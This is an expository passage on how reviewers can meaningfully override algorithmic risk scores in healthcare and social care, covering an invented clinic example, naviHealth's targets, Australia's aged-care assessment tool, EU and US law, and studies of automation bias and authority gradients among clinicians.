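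With only six serious cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 82. Even 8 is well above the ratio of about 2 needed to justify giving a refused patient a place at the invented clinic. But those doctors had just examined the child, and nobody has shown that a feeling about a chart is nearly as informative.

Reviewers can also use the two conditions to judge whose intuition to take seriously at a weekly meeting. Ward nurses find out within hours whether a patient who worried them got worse. Reviewers at the clinic seldom learn what happened to a patient they refused, so years of meetings may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Even a senior clinician with excellent bedside intuition can be poor at predicting who will be readmitted within six months.

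The same caution applies to some of the doctors in *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025), an anthropologist's account of hospitals that use AI. Dermatologists with a tool that rates photographs of moles told van Voorst that they sometimes sensed its advice was wrong but couldn't explain how they knew. "You just know," said one who had finished medical training a little over three years earlier. If these doctors act on an alarm and remove a mole, the laboratory tells them whether it was cancer, but they may never find out if they dismiss the alarm. Van Voorst did not check how often their feelings were right.

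One of the dermatologists nevertheless responded well to a feeling he couldn't explain. When he saw a high-risk result, he zoomed in on the photograph, said that something was off, and decided to see the patient in person before doing anything else. Such a feeling is often a good reason to collect more information, even if it doesn't yet justify changing the decision.

Staff with no experience to compare with the output can't do even that. At an Estonian laboratory, van Voorst watched researchers use an AI system to find patterns in blood samples, a task no one had ever done by hand. They treated its results as facts, and the head of department told her the system made no mistakes.

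### One override, written twice

A 74-year-old woman with heart failure has a score of 22% at the invented clinic. The threshold is 30%, so she won't get a place on the support programme unless somebody intervenes. One of the medical students telephoned her on the morning of the meeting and wants to override the decision. Here are two ways to write it down:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
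| What I observed | "Seems unwell to me" | She stopped for breath in the middle of two sentences. Since Sunday she has slept in an armchair because she can't breathe lying flat |
| Why the score misses it | Blank | The system calculated the score on Friday and has no input for symptoms |
| What I propose | Give her a place | Give her a place, and have a clinician assess her today |
| What would show I'm wrong | Blank | She has slept in the chair for months because of her back, and her weight and oxygen level haven't changed |

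Both versions may come from the same telephone call and the same worry. With the first, the senior clinician can do little except decide whether to trust the student or the score, and will probably trust the score. The second gives the clinician something to examine. New breathlessness when lying down is a well-known sign of worsening heart failure, and the time of the calculation is easy to look up.

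The second version also changes the odds more. Before the call, the odds that the decision was wrong are 1 to 19. Suppose reviewers would write "seems unwell" about 60% of wrongly refused patients and 30% of rightly refused ones. The impression is then twice as common among wrong decisions, so the odds become 2 to 19, or a 9.5% chance, just below the 10% bar. Suppose new breathlessness when lying down turns up in 20% of wrongly refused patients and 2% of rightly refused ones. It is ten times as common among wrong decisions, so this finding alone would make the odds 10 to 19, or a 34% chance. These percentages are invented, but the breathlessness is stronger evidence because many people sound unwell on the telephone and few have just started sleeping in a chair.

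People are most tempted to skip the last row of the form. That row gives the others a quick way to test the override, and when the clinician examines her that afternoon, the student finds out whether the worry was justified. Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs this kind of feedback.

Senior staff can often turn the first version into the second by asking, "What did you notice?" The student may have noticed the breathlessness without realising that it mattered. If the student still can't say, the form should allow "concerned, can't yet explain" as an answer. That answer should lead to another call or an examination within a day, and any decision based on the score should wait until then. Otherwise the clinic will lose some of its best warnings, or teach people to invent reasons for them.

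A fact can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. "Oxygen 91%" sounds much more convincing than "seems unwell", but some patients with chronic lung disease have that reading every day. Reviewers should ask whether the fact is new and whether it is unusual for this patient, as they would with any number the system produced.

### The objection that overrides let bias in

The most serious argument for making overrides difficult is that a score treats patients with the same recorded facts in the same way, while reviewers may not. Bail decisions in Kentucky provide good evidence for this. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For low and moderate scores, the recommended decision was release without money bail, but judges could depart from it by giving a brief reason.

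In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more than judges elsewhere, so racial gaps widened partly because of where defendants lived. Having to give a reason did not prevent any of this, because a judge could use the same stock phrase for any defendant and did not have to explain why a similar defendant had gone free.

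In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation in itself made judges more lenient in borderline cases. The recommendation probably protected them from blame if the defendant went on to commit a crime. Being protected for agreeing with a system can therefore have good effects if the system is right, and a clinic that made overrides effortless would lose some of those benefits.

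Asking for an observed fact is stricter than accepting a stock phrase, but it can introduce bias. The woman with heart failure could describe her nights in the armchair. A patient who is deaf, speaks little English or has no telephone gives the student fewer facts to write down, so a wrong score may go uncorrected. The clinic should arrange interpreters and home visits, and should compare how often reviewers override similar scores in different groups of patients.

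The clinic can't detect this kind of unfairness if reviewers give reasons only when they override a score. Suppose they override the score to give one breathless patient a place, but agree with it when they refuse another. The file will contain a reason for the first decision and only a tick for the second. To find out why the reviewers treated the two patients differently, the clinic also needs their reason for agreeing with the score.

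### Whose reasons to ask for

The clinic could require written reasons for overrides only, for every decision, or for a random sample of decisions. The table assumes that reviewers read 12 cases a week, override the score in two and take a minute to write each reason.

| Reasons required for | Time per week | Writing saved by agreeing | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 2 minutes | 1 minute per case | Why reviewers disagreed, but not why they accepted wrong scores |
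| Every decision | 12 minutes | None | Why reviewers decided either way |
| A random quarter of decisions | 3 minutes on average | None | The same, but with a reason for only one override every two weeks |

The first arrangement is the most common and takes the least work. It adds only a minute, but that minute comes on top of the discomfort the GPs described and the self-doubt that builds up when people repeatedly disagree with a system, and reviewers are tired by the end of an hour. Any target for finishing cases would add to the pressure.

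The random sample adds little work and removes the incentive to agree with the score, provided the form selects cases only after the reviewer has entered a decision. If reviewers know in advance which cases need a reason, they can skim the others. The main drawback is that most overrides would have no explanation, and the next clinician to treat the patient needs one.

The evidence for asking about every decision is indirect. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of automation bias if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves and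 don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that. Reviewers who believe that the organisation wants them to agree with the score can therefore easily write reasons for agreeing.

Reasons for agreement can also become as empty as "reason not listed", so "agree with score" shouldn't count as a reason. The reviewer should have to name a fact from the record or from the patient, such as "walks to the shops daily, no admissions since 2023".

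The independent first reading solves much of this problem. If reviewers write a decision and one supporting fact before they see the score, they don't yet know whether they are agreeing or disagreeing with it, and both take the same work. Writing down the fact takes extra time, so the clinic might review ten cases a week instead of 12.

After the score appears, the form should require a further explanation only if the score conflicts with the reviewer's first decision. The reviewer then writes why the score might not reflect the fact behind that decision and what would show that the reviewer is wrong. Reviewers who change their decision to match the score should have to write as much as those who override the score, so that changing it saves them no work.

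## Securing the authority to override

A reviewer can read the case first, find a decisive fact, write it down clearly and still change nothing. That nearly happened to Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to follow the sepsis protocol. An organisation can take away a reviewer's authority by forbidding overrides, or by allowing them but making them so burdensome that hardly anyone uses them.

The rule for worthwhile overrides shows how a cost can do the work of a ban. Suppose that overriding a score costs the reviewer something personally, such as an awkward meeting with a manager. Call this cost k and measure it in the same units as b, the harm an override avoids if it is right, and c, the harm it causes if it is wrong. A reviewer who takes k into account will override only when

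p × b > (1 − p) × c + k

which means

p > (c + k) / (b + c)

For a refused patient at the invented clinic, b is 9 and c is 1. The bar is 10% if the reviewer's personal cost, k, is 0, 50% if k is 4, and 100% if k is 9. At 100%, a reviewer who weighs things this way never overrides a refusal, although the rules still allow it.

### Targets for staying close to the prediction

The best-known allegations of this kind concern nH Predict, an algorithm owned by naviHealth, which the US insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. When an older patient leaves hospital for a nursing home to recover, nH Predict uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long the stay will last. Case managers then follow the patient's progress, and physicians sign the decision to stop paying.

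In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth had set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

A margin of 1% leaves very little room for judgement. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 340 days in total. If the target applies to the total, the case manager can exceed the prediction by only 3.4 days. An extra week for one patient is more than twice that.

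STAT also described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, who was covered by a different insurer that used naviHealth. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her notes, she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge ruled in her favour more than a year later.

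UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the 90% rate can't be applied to denials in general.

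In February 2025 the federal judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the breach of contract claims go ahead, partly because the plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the allegations, but it doesn't show that the algorithm or the targets caused it.

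### Pressure without a written target

Staff can feel pressure to agree with an automated score even when official policy leaves the decision to them. Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed hotline workers and supervisors in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). The county described the score as one of several sources of information, but workers spoke of organisational pressure not to disagree with it too often, and this affected how much they relied on it.

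The workers also had a good reason to disagree with the score. It predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they were mainly trying to decide whether the child was safe now. A worker could therefore accept the prediction and still think it was the wrong basis for that decision. Someone who only counts disagreements would mistake this for distrust of the score.

The study covers a small group at one agency, and it records what staff felt, not what managers did. Their response to the miscalculated scores shows that they still used their judgement despite the pressure. A companion study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) suggests that if the county had followed the score alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 under the workers' actual decisions. The county never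 intended to decide by the score alone, but the more it discouraged disagreement, the closer it would have come to doing so.

An organisation may deliberately make some overrides harder than others. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a mandatory label but not to investigate a family with a low score. This difference is reasonable if missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit. The organisation should then make that choice openly and explain it, which it can't do while denying that staff face pressure not to override.

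### How Australia removed an override

Australia's government went further and removed the override. Its Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help such as nursing, cleaning and transport for older people who live at home. An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. An official called an assessment delegate then formally makes the decision.

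Assessors had expected more freedom to change the tool's results. The override was available in trials, and according to HelloCare (2025), a May 2025 guide for assessors let them accept or adjust the result. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* contrasts that guide with the manual for 1 November, which expressly forbids overriding the level. Care providers and assessors told the outlet they had heard about the change only a few days before it took effect.

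The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, under freedom of information, its talking points for calls to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch. According to these, staff could still override the result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but had to accept the algorithm's level for continuing support at home. The department's stated reason was that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level and does not allow a different one. It said it would monitor use of the override through its contracts with the assessment organisations, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

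The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 7*, updated for June 2026, says the software still lets an assessor change one continuing level to another, but that assessors "must not" do so and delegates must not approve it. Some of the guide's sample screens still show the forbidden override, including one that raises a person from level 1 to level 4 because of "higher level service needs". Someone who looked only at the screens would conclude that assessors could overrule the system.

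The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports on a Senate hearing where Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a department official, called the role "a point of check and balance" and said the delegate confirms that assessors have filled in the tool as trained. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and to state that the answers accurately represent the person. Assessors can describe anything else in free-text boxes, which help them write a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use this text.

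This checks only the inputs. An assessor who has spent up to three hours with someone may meet the first three conditions for changing a wrong decision, but not the fourth, because the assessor has no legal authority to change it.

### The argument from consistency

The government has a serious reason to prefer the algorithm. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level overall, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The department also stresses that the tool follows published rules and is not artificial intelligence. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated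 Assessment Tool algorithm* that the minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the tool relies on assessors' clinical judgement because they enter the answers, and that he emphasised the word "consistency".

The Kentucky bail decisions support this argument, since they show that decision-makers with discretion can treat similar people differently. But a consistent algorithm can still be inaccurate. If it has no question about a decisive fact, it will make the same mistake for everyone to whom the fact applies. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that no studies show how well the tool's assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. A government could also pursue consistency by allowing overrides and comparing how different assessors use them.

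The department cites the more than 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm as evidence that it can be trusted. A review of that data by the consultancy Taylor Fry, included in the department's own papers, considered whether the data was good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside existing funding decisions. It expressly did not consider whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The review also found that assessors had used some of the clinical questionnaires, including those for depression and incontinence, in fewer than 3% of assessments, probably because few people met the criteria for them. An algorithm has the least data on rare problems, and an experienced assessor is most likely to have something to add on them.

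Requests for review have risen from about 14 a month to about 140. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 170 in the whole of 2024–25 and 989 since November 2025. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989 and changed the decision in 132 of those, or 22%. Many of the rest had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. Of the decisions it either confirmed or changed, the department changed 59%.

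These figures show that the department itself won't defend some of the algorithm's decisions. They don't show how common such decisions are, because people ask for a review when they think something has gone wrong. Adrian Morgan, who manages a home care provider, said that 37% of his company's requests for a higher level had been rejected since the change, compared with virtually none before it. But providers earn more from higher levels, and the old system, which rejected almost nothing, may have been too generous, so his figures can't show which system was closer to right.

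### A way to correct the answers

The government has since reopened the process in stages:

| Period | What staff who disagree with a continuing funding level can do |
|---|---|
| Trials and guidance up to May 2025 | Adjust the level |
| From 1 November 2025 | Accept the level; the older person can request a review within 28 days |
| From 29 June 2026 | Correct the answers once, if the delegate sends the assessment back, and run the algorithm again |
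| Expected from January 2027 | Refer an exceptional case to the department |

Until the June change, an assessor who had finalised an assessment couldn't edit it, even after noticing a mistake. Now the delegate can return it with notes on particular topics, and the assessor must explain what they corrected or why they changed nothing. The delegate can see both the original and the new result. In The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround and "not really a fix". It helps if an assessor entered a wrong answer, but if every answer is right and the level is still unsuitable, the assessor has nothing to correct.

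In July the government announced that clinical delegates will refer complex cases to the department when the result doesn't reflect the person's needs, according to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026). This gives staff a way to escalate a case, but staff at the assessment still can't change the result themselves.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a critical report on 26 October 2026. He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He found that the trials the department relied on had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not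 test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his finding that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it created.

Handing the power to override back to assessors is much less useful if they aren't competent to judge the case. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, summarising The Guardian, says the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their role requires.

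The department merely noted the recommendation for an override. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee made the same demand a month later, on 26 November. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says the committee wants the law changed immediately. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to restore the override. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

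### What happens when only the inputs can change

If staff can't change a result they believe is wrong but can change the answers that produce it, some will change the answers. A nurse who thinks a patient needs more help might record that he "always" needs help with washing when the truth is "sometimes", and may see this as a way to get a fair result from an unfair form. Australia's design creates this temptation because the algorithm uses only the structured answers, not what assessors write in the free-text boxes, though this doesn't show that Australian assessors change their answers.

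Better evidence comes from child welfare. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Devansh Saxena and colleagues spent eight months studying an agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. Its staff used the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a questionnaire designed to describe a child's needs. The agency also used the scores to set foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, and caseworkers learned to score children's needs higher so that foster parents would receive more money and keep the child.

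The caseworkers were trying to help, and they may often have been right that a family needed the money. But the questionnaire was no longer a reliable account of the child, and anyone who used it to plan treatment would start from exaggerated problems. The study relied on observation and interviews, so it can't show how often this happened. The caseworkers wanted to correct a payment, while a clinical reviewer would usually want to correct a risk score. Both have the same incentive to alter the answers, because honest ones produce a result they think is wrong.

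The damage can spread to other patients if the organisation retrains its system on the altered records. Suppose that 100 of the invented clinic's patients have had a fall, that 36 of them are later readmitted, and that a fall is the only fact the system uses. It gives each of them a score of 36%, above the threshold of 30%. Staff who can't override the score then add a fall to the records of 100 other patients who they think need a place, and 22 of those are readmitted. In the new data, 58 of 200 patients with a recorded fall were readmitted:

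(36 + 22) / 200 = 29%

After retraining, the patients who really fell score 29% and lose their places. Staff who want to help them now have to exaggerate something else. The clinic's reports show that reviewers agree with every score, because the false entries hide their disagreements. A doctor may also order tests for a fall that never happened.

Reviewers still need to correct genuine mistakes, so the clinic can't lock the inputs. It can ask for the source of each correction, such as a discharge letter, and keep the old value next to the new one. It should also hide the recalculated score until the reviewer has saved the correction, which makes it harder to try different answers until the score crosses the threshold. Australia's limit of one return per assessment has a similar effect, but it also blocks the correction of a second honest mistake. These safeguards will work well only if reviewers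 can also say openly that a decision is wrong even though the data are right.

### What the law requires

Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, address whether a person could have changed a decision, while others address only whether a person took part in it. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

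These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A European version of the Australian tool would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because the overseer could not lawfully reverse its output. A target like naviHealth's is a harder case, because reviewers would formally keep the power to override. A regulator would have to decide whether someone who can be dismissed for using that power has the authority that Article 26 requires.

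Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. If the article is read literally, one person's signature could exempt a decision from it. European data protection authorities have tried to close that gap with guidelines that require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

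In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. By the same reasoning, a clinic's score could count as the decision if reviewers routinely sign off on what it implies.

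The court did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. Frequent agreement between clinicians and the score can't settle the question, but a clinic's record of the judgments clinicians made before seeing the score would help.

American rules on health insurance concentrate on denials. In Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide Medicare benefits, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Under guidance that CMS published in February 2024, insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they can't end the care because of that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. Insurers that follow this guidance can't repeat what STAT described in Frances Walter's case.

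California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in these reviews but bars the AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the relevant clinical issues must decide medical necessity and consider the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

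| Rule | Competence | Authority to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system must help overseers understand its limits | Yes, the system must make it possible |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in the guidelines | Only in the guidelines |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes, in the relevant field | Implied, since the review comes before the denial |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, in the relevant clinical issues | Yes, the clinician decides |
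| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director | Yes, through independent judgement |

The wording of Article 22 therefore tests only whether a person was present, while the other provisions test competence, authority or both. None of them sets a minimum time for a review or expressly bans a target for how often reviewers agree with the automated result. An older California law comes close to banning such targets, because it requires health plans to show that medical decisions are "unhindered by fiscal and administrative management".

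The American rules also leave a gap that matters for a weekly review, because they apply when an insurer refuses care, and a patient whom a clinic's score passes over may never have requested any. The 90 low-risk patients at the invented clinic are in that position, and they receive no refusal they could appeal.

### The minimum a reviewer needs

Reviewers need the power to change the decision themselves. At the invented clinic, an override that gives a patient a place should take effect when the reviewer saves it. The clinic could ask a second clinician to agree before a reviewer takes a place away, because wrongly taking a place away does more harm than wrongly giving one. Neither kind of override should need approval from the manager who pays for the places.

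Reviewers also need the hour protected in the rota, with someone else covering the ward or the telephone. Otherwise each override takes time from another patient or the reviewer's lunch break, which adds to k however supportive the managers are.

No one should have a target for agreeing with the scores, even an informal one such as a manager's remark that "we're overriding rather a lot lately". Nor should bonuses or contracts depend on how many places the clinic fills. Managers can still question an individual override, provided that they discuss the facts of the case and are as willing to question an agreement.

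Finally, reviewers need a named person to turn to when they can't resolve a case, for example because the programme is full or the software won't accept a change. That person should be a clinician outside the programme's budget, with the power to settle the matter and a deputy to cover holidays. For the woman with heart failure who sleeps in her armchair, the clinic might give that clinician until the end of the day to decide. If nobody has answered by then, the reviewer's decision should override the score.

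## Giving junior reviewers and medical students a say that counts

The reviewer who telephoned the woman with heart failure is a medical student, who has the decisive fact but can't decide who gets a place on a programme. The senior clinician has that authority, but will correct the decision only if the student mentions the fact and the clinician takes it seriously.

Clinics have sensible reasons for giving this work to juniors. Their time costs less, and a student can spend 15 minutes on the phone with a patient when a senior clinician can't. Reading cases is also good training, and a teaching hospital has to find cases for its students anyway.

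But juniors are badly placed to contradict a score. They usually haven't seen enough similar cases to argue from experience. The senior in the room may be assessing them and may also have helped choose the system, so a student who calls the score wrong can seem to be criticising their assessor. This difference in standing, which makes it risky for a junior to contradict a senior or a system seniors endorse, is called the authority gradient.

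The authority gradient adds to k, the personal burden of an override, so a student may keep quiet about a refusal even when their doubt is strong enough to justify overriding it.

### Experience and wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

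According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the two less experienced groups had 11 members each, and the most experienced group had five, who averaged more than 15 years in the job. The middle group did barely better than the beginners, so the evidence that experience helps comes from five people, who still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Later results disagree with one another. Schlicker and colleagues report that experience made no difference in their heart-sound experiment, but they give no figures in the main text, and only 11 of their 48 participants were experienced doctors. Three other studies compare juniors and seniors in more detail:

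- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging reports with a risk estimate that was sometimes wrong.
- Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without software that sometimes raised false alarms.
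- Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants diagnosed them alone, then again with suggestions from an invented AI system that was wrong about three.

| Task | What the two figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
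| Mammograms | Correct category with a right suggestion, then with a wrong one | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Breast-imaging reports | Correct next step with a right estimate, then with a wrong one | 77%, 45% | 91%, 89% |
| Brain arteries | Healthy segments rated "certainly" clear without the software, then with a false alarm | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
| Eardrums | Correct diagnosis without help, then with a wrong suggestion | 35%, 17% | 56%, 36% |

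The eardrum study helps explain the disagreement, because the researchers recorded what people thought before they saw any advice. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced doctors were right about twice as often as the students, but mainly because they had been more accurate before seeing it. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18.

Hedman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system misled less experienced doctors more often, which is true in a narrower sense. Their figures imply that when doctors had a right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion, the least experienced gave up the right answer about 55% of the time and the most experienced about 47%. The difference is small and comes from only three photographs. Dratsch and colleagues showed a suggestion with every mammogram, so their results can't distinguish resisting bad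 advice from knowing more about mammograms.

Skill at the task may matter more than years in medicine. The trainees who held firm in the breast-imaging study had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, and the three readers who weren't swayed by the false alarms were qualified neuroradiologists. The participants in the heart-sound experiment came from many specialties, and only about one in nine worked in cardiology. None of these studies was designed to separate skill from seniority, and the groups are small, so this is only a plausible reading.

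If it is right, a clinic can't assume that its senior clinician, however experienced on the wards, will catch whatever the students miss.

Seniors may still check a system differently from juniors. When Zhu and colleagues watched 16 clinicians use their risk tool, the seniors probed its reasoning for flaws, while the juniors examined less of the underlying data and used the tool to organise their own analysis. A student who works through the system's list of risk factors is unlikely to think of a fact that isn't on it.

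### When juniors are right to defer

Novices often do best by following a good system. The invented system in the eardrum study was right on 86% of the photographs. Students who could see its suggestions were right on 74%, and the most experienced doctors on 80%, so both groups would have done better to copy it every time.

Junior readers can gain a lot from software assistance. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists used written reports on neck arteries to classify plaque by type. With a language model's help, the two juniors' agreement with an expert panel rose from 62% to 88%, above the 77% the two seniors reached unaided. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with the software.

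Novices don't always gain more than experts, though. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted six studies in which AI helped non-experts more, two in which it helped experts more and nine in which it helped both about equally. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors benefit most from a correct alert, but that a wrong one can also harm their decisions most.

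The strongest evidence that juniors should defer to an AI system comes from cases where they rejected its answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. When junior residents disagreed with the system and rejected its answer, they were right in 8 of 48 cases (17%, calculated from the published totals). Professors were right in 11 of 26 (42%), so both groups are usually wrong when they overrule a system like this.

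An objection can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In the hypothetical clinic, an objection needs at least a 10% chance of being right to justify giving a refused patient a place, and 90% to justify taking a place away from an accepted patient. Objections that are right 17% of the time would meet the first threshold, but neither the residents nor the professors came near the second. A student's doubts should therefore count for much more when the score refuses a patient than when it accepts one.

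The ear study also gave the clinicians and the system the same image, but a student who has just phoned a patient may know something that wasn't included in the score.

### Speaking up in front of seniors

The classic evidence on authority gradients comes from hospital teams that had no scoring system. In 2000, Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich published a survey of airline crews and hospital staff. Among pilots, 97% rejected the idea that juniors should not question seniors' decisions, compared with only 55% of consultant surgeons.

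Two old experiments show how much behaviour can depend on the circumstances. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were ready to give it when the researchers stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with an overdose of a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give it. The second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered, but a clinic can arrange for junior reviewers to know the subject and have a peer to consult.

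The senior's manner also affects whether juniors speak up. In 2014 Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist in a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged speaking up. The surgeon then made a deliberate mistake, and 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The simulation put no real patient or grade at stake, so the exact figures won't carry over to a clinic. Still, a senior can encourage juniors to speak with one sentence at the start of a meeting, which takes less effort than most safety measures.

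Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can raise concerns and admit uncertainty without suffering for it. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) found that, among 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, those who reported less psychological safety were more inclined to override alerts, though one might expect the opposite. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly linked to the intention to override.

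This doesn't mean that a frightened team checks a system better. The questionnaire described situations in which an alert appears and asked nurses how likely they would be to dismiss or change it. A nurse can dismiss an alert without contradicting anyone, whereas a student at a weekly review has to object aloud in front of a senior. A nurse who would dismiss every alert, good or bad, would also get a high score on the scale.

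The survey also has the usual limits of self-report. Clej and colleagues asked all their questions at one time, had no logs of what nurses did, and found that only about one in five had received any formal training on the tools. What people say about AI can differ a good deal from what they do. The nurses who distrusted wrong recommendations, for example, still accepted half of them.

In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, Heslin (2026) considers what a supervisor should do when a student and a system disagree. In one invented case, a student thinks a 52-year-old woman with chest pain can go home, but a risk tool recommends admission. Heslin suggests the supervisor state the disagreement openly, ask what the student and the tool each relied on, consider what the tool might be missing, and then decide, which treats the score as one more opinion that needs reasons.

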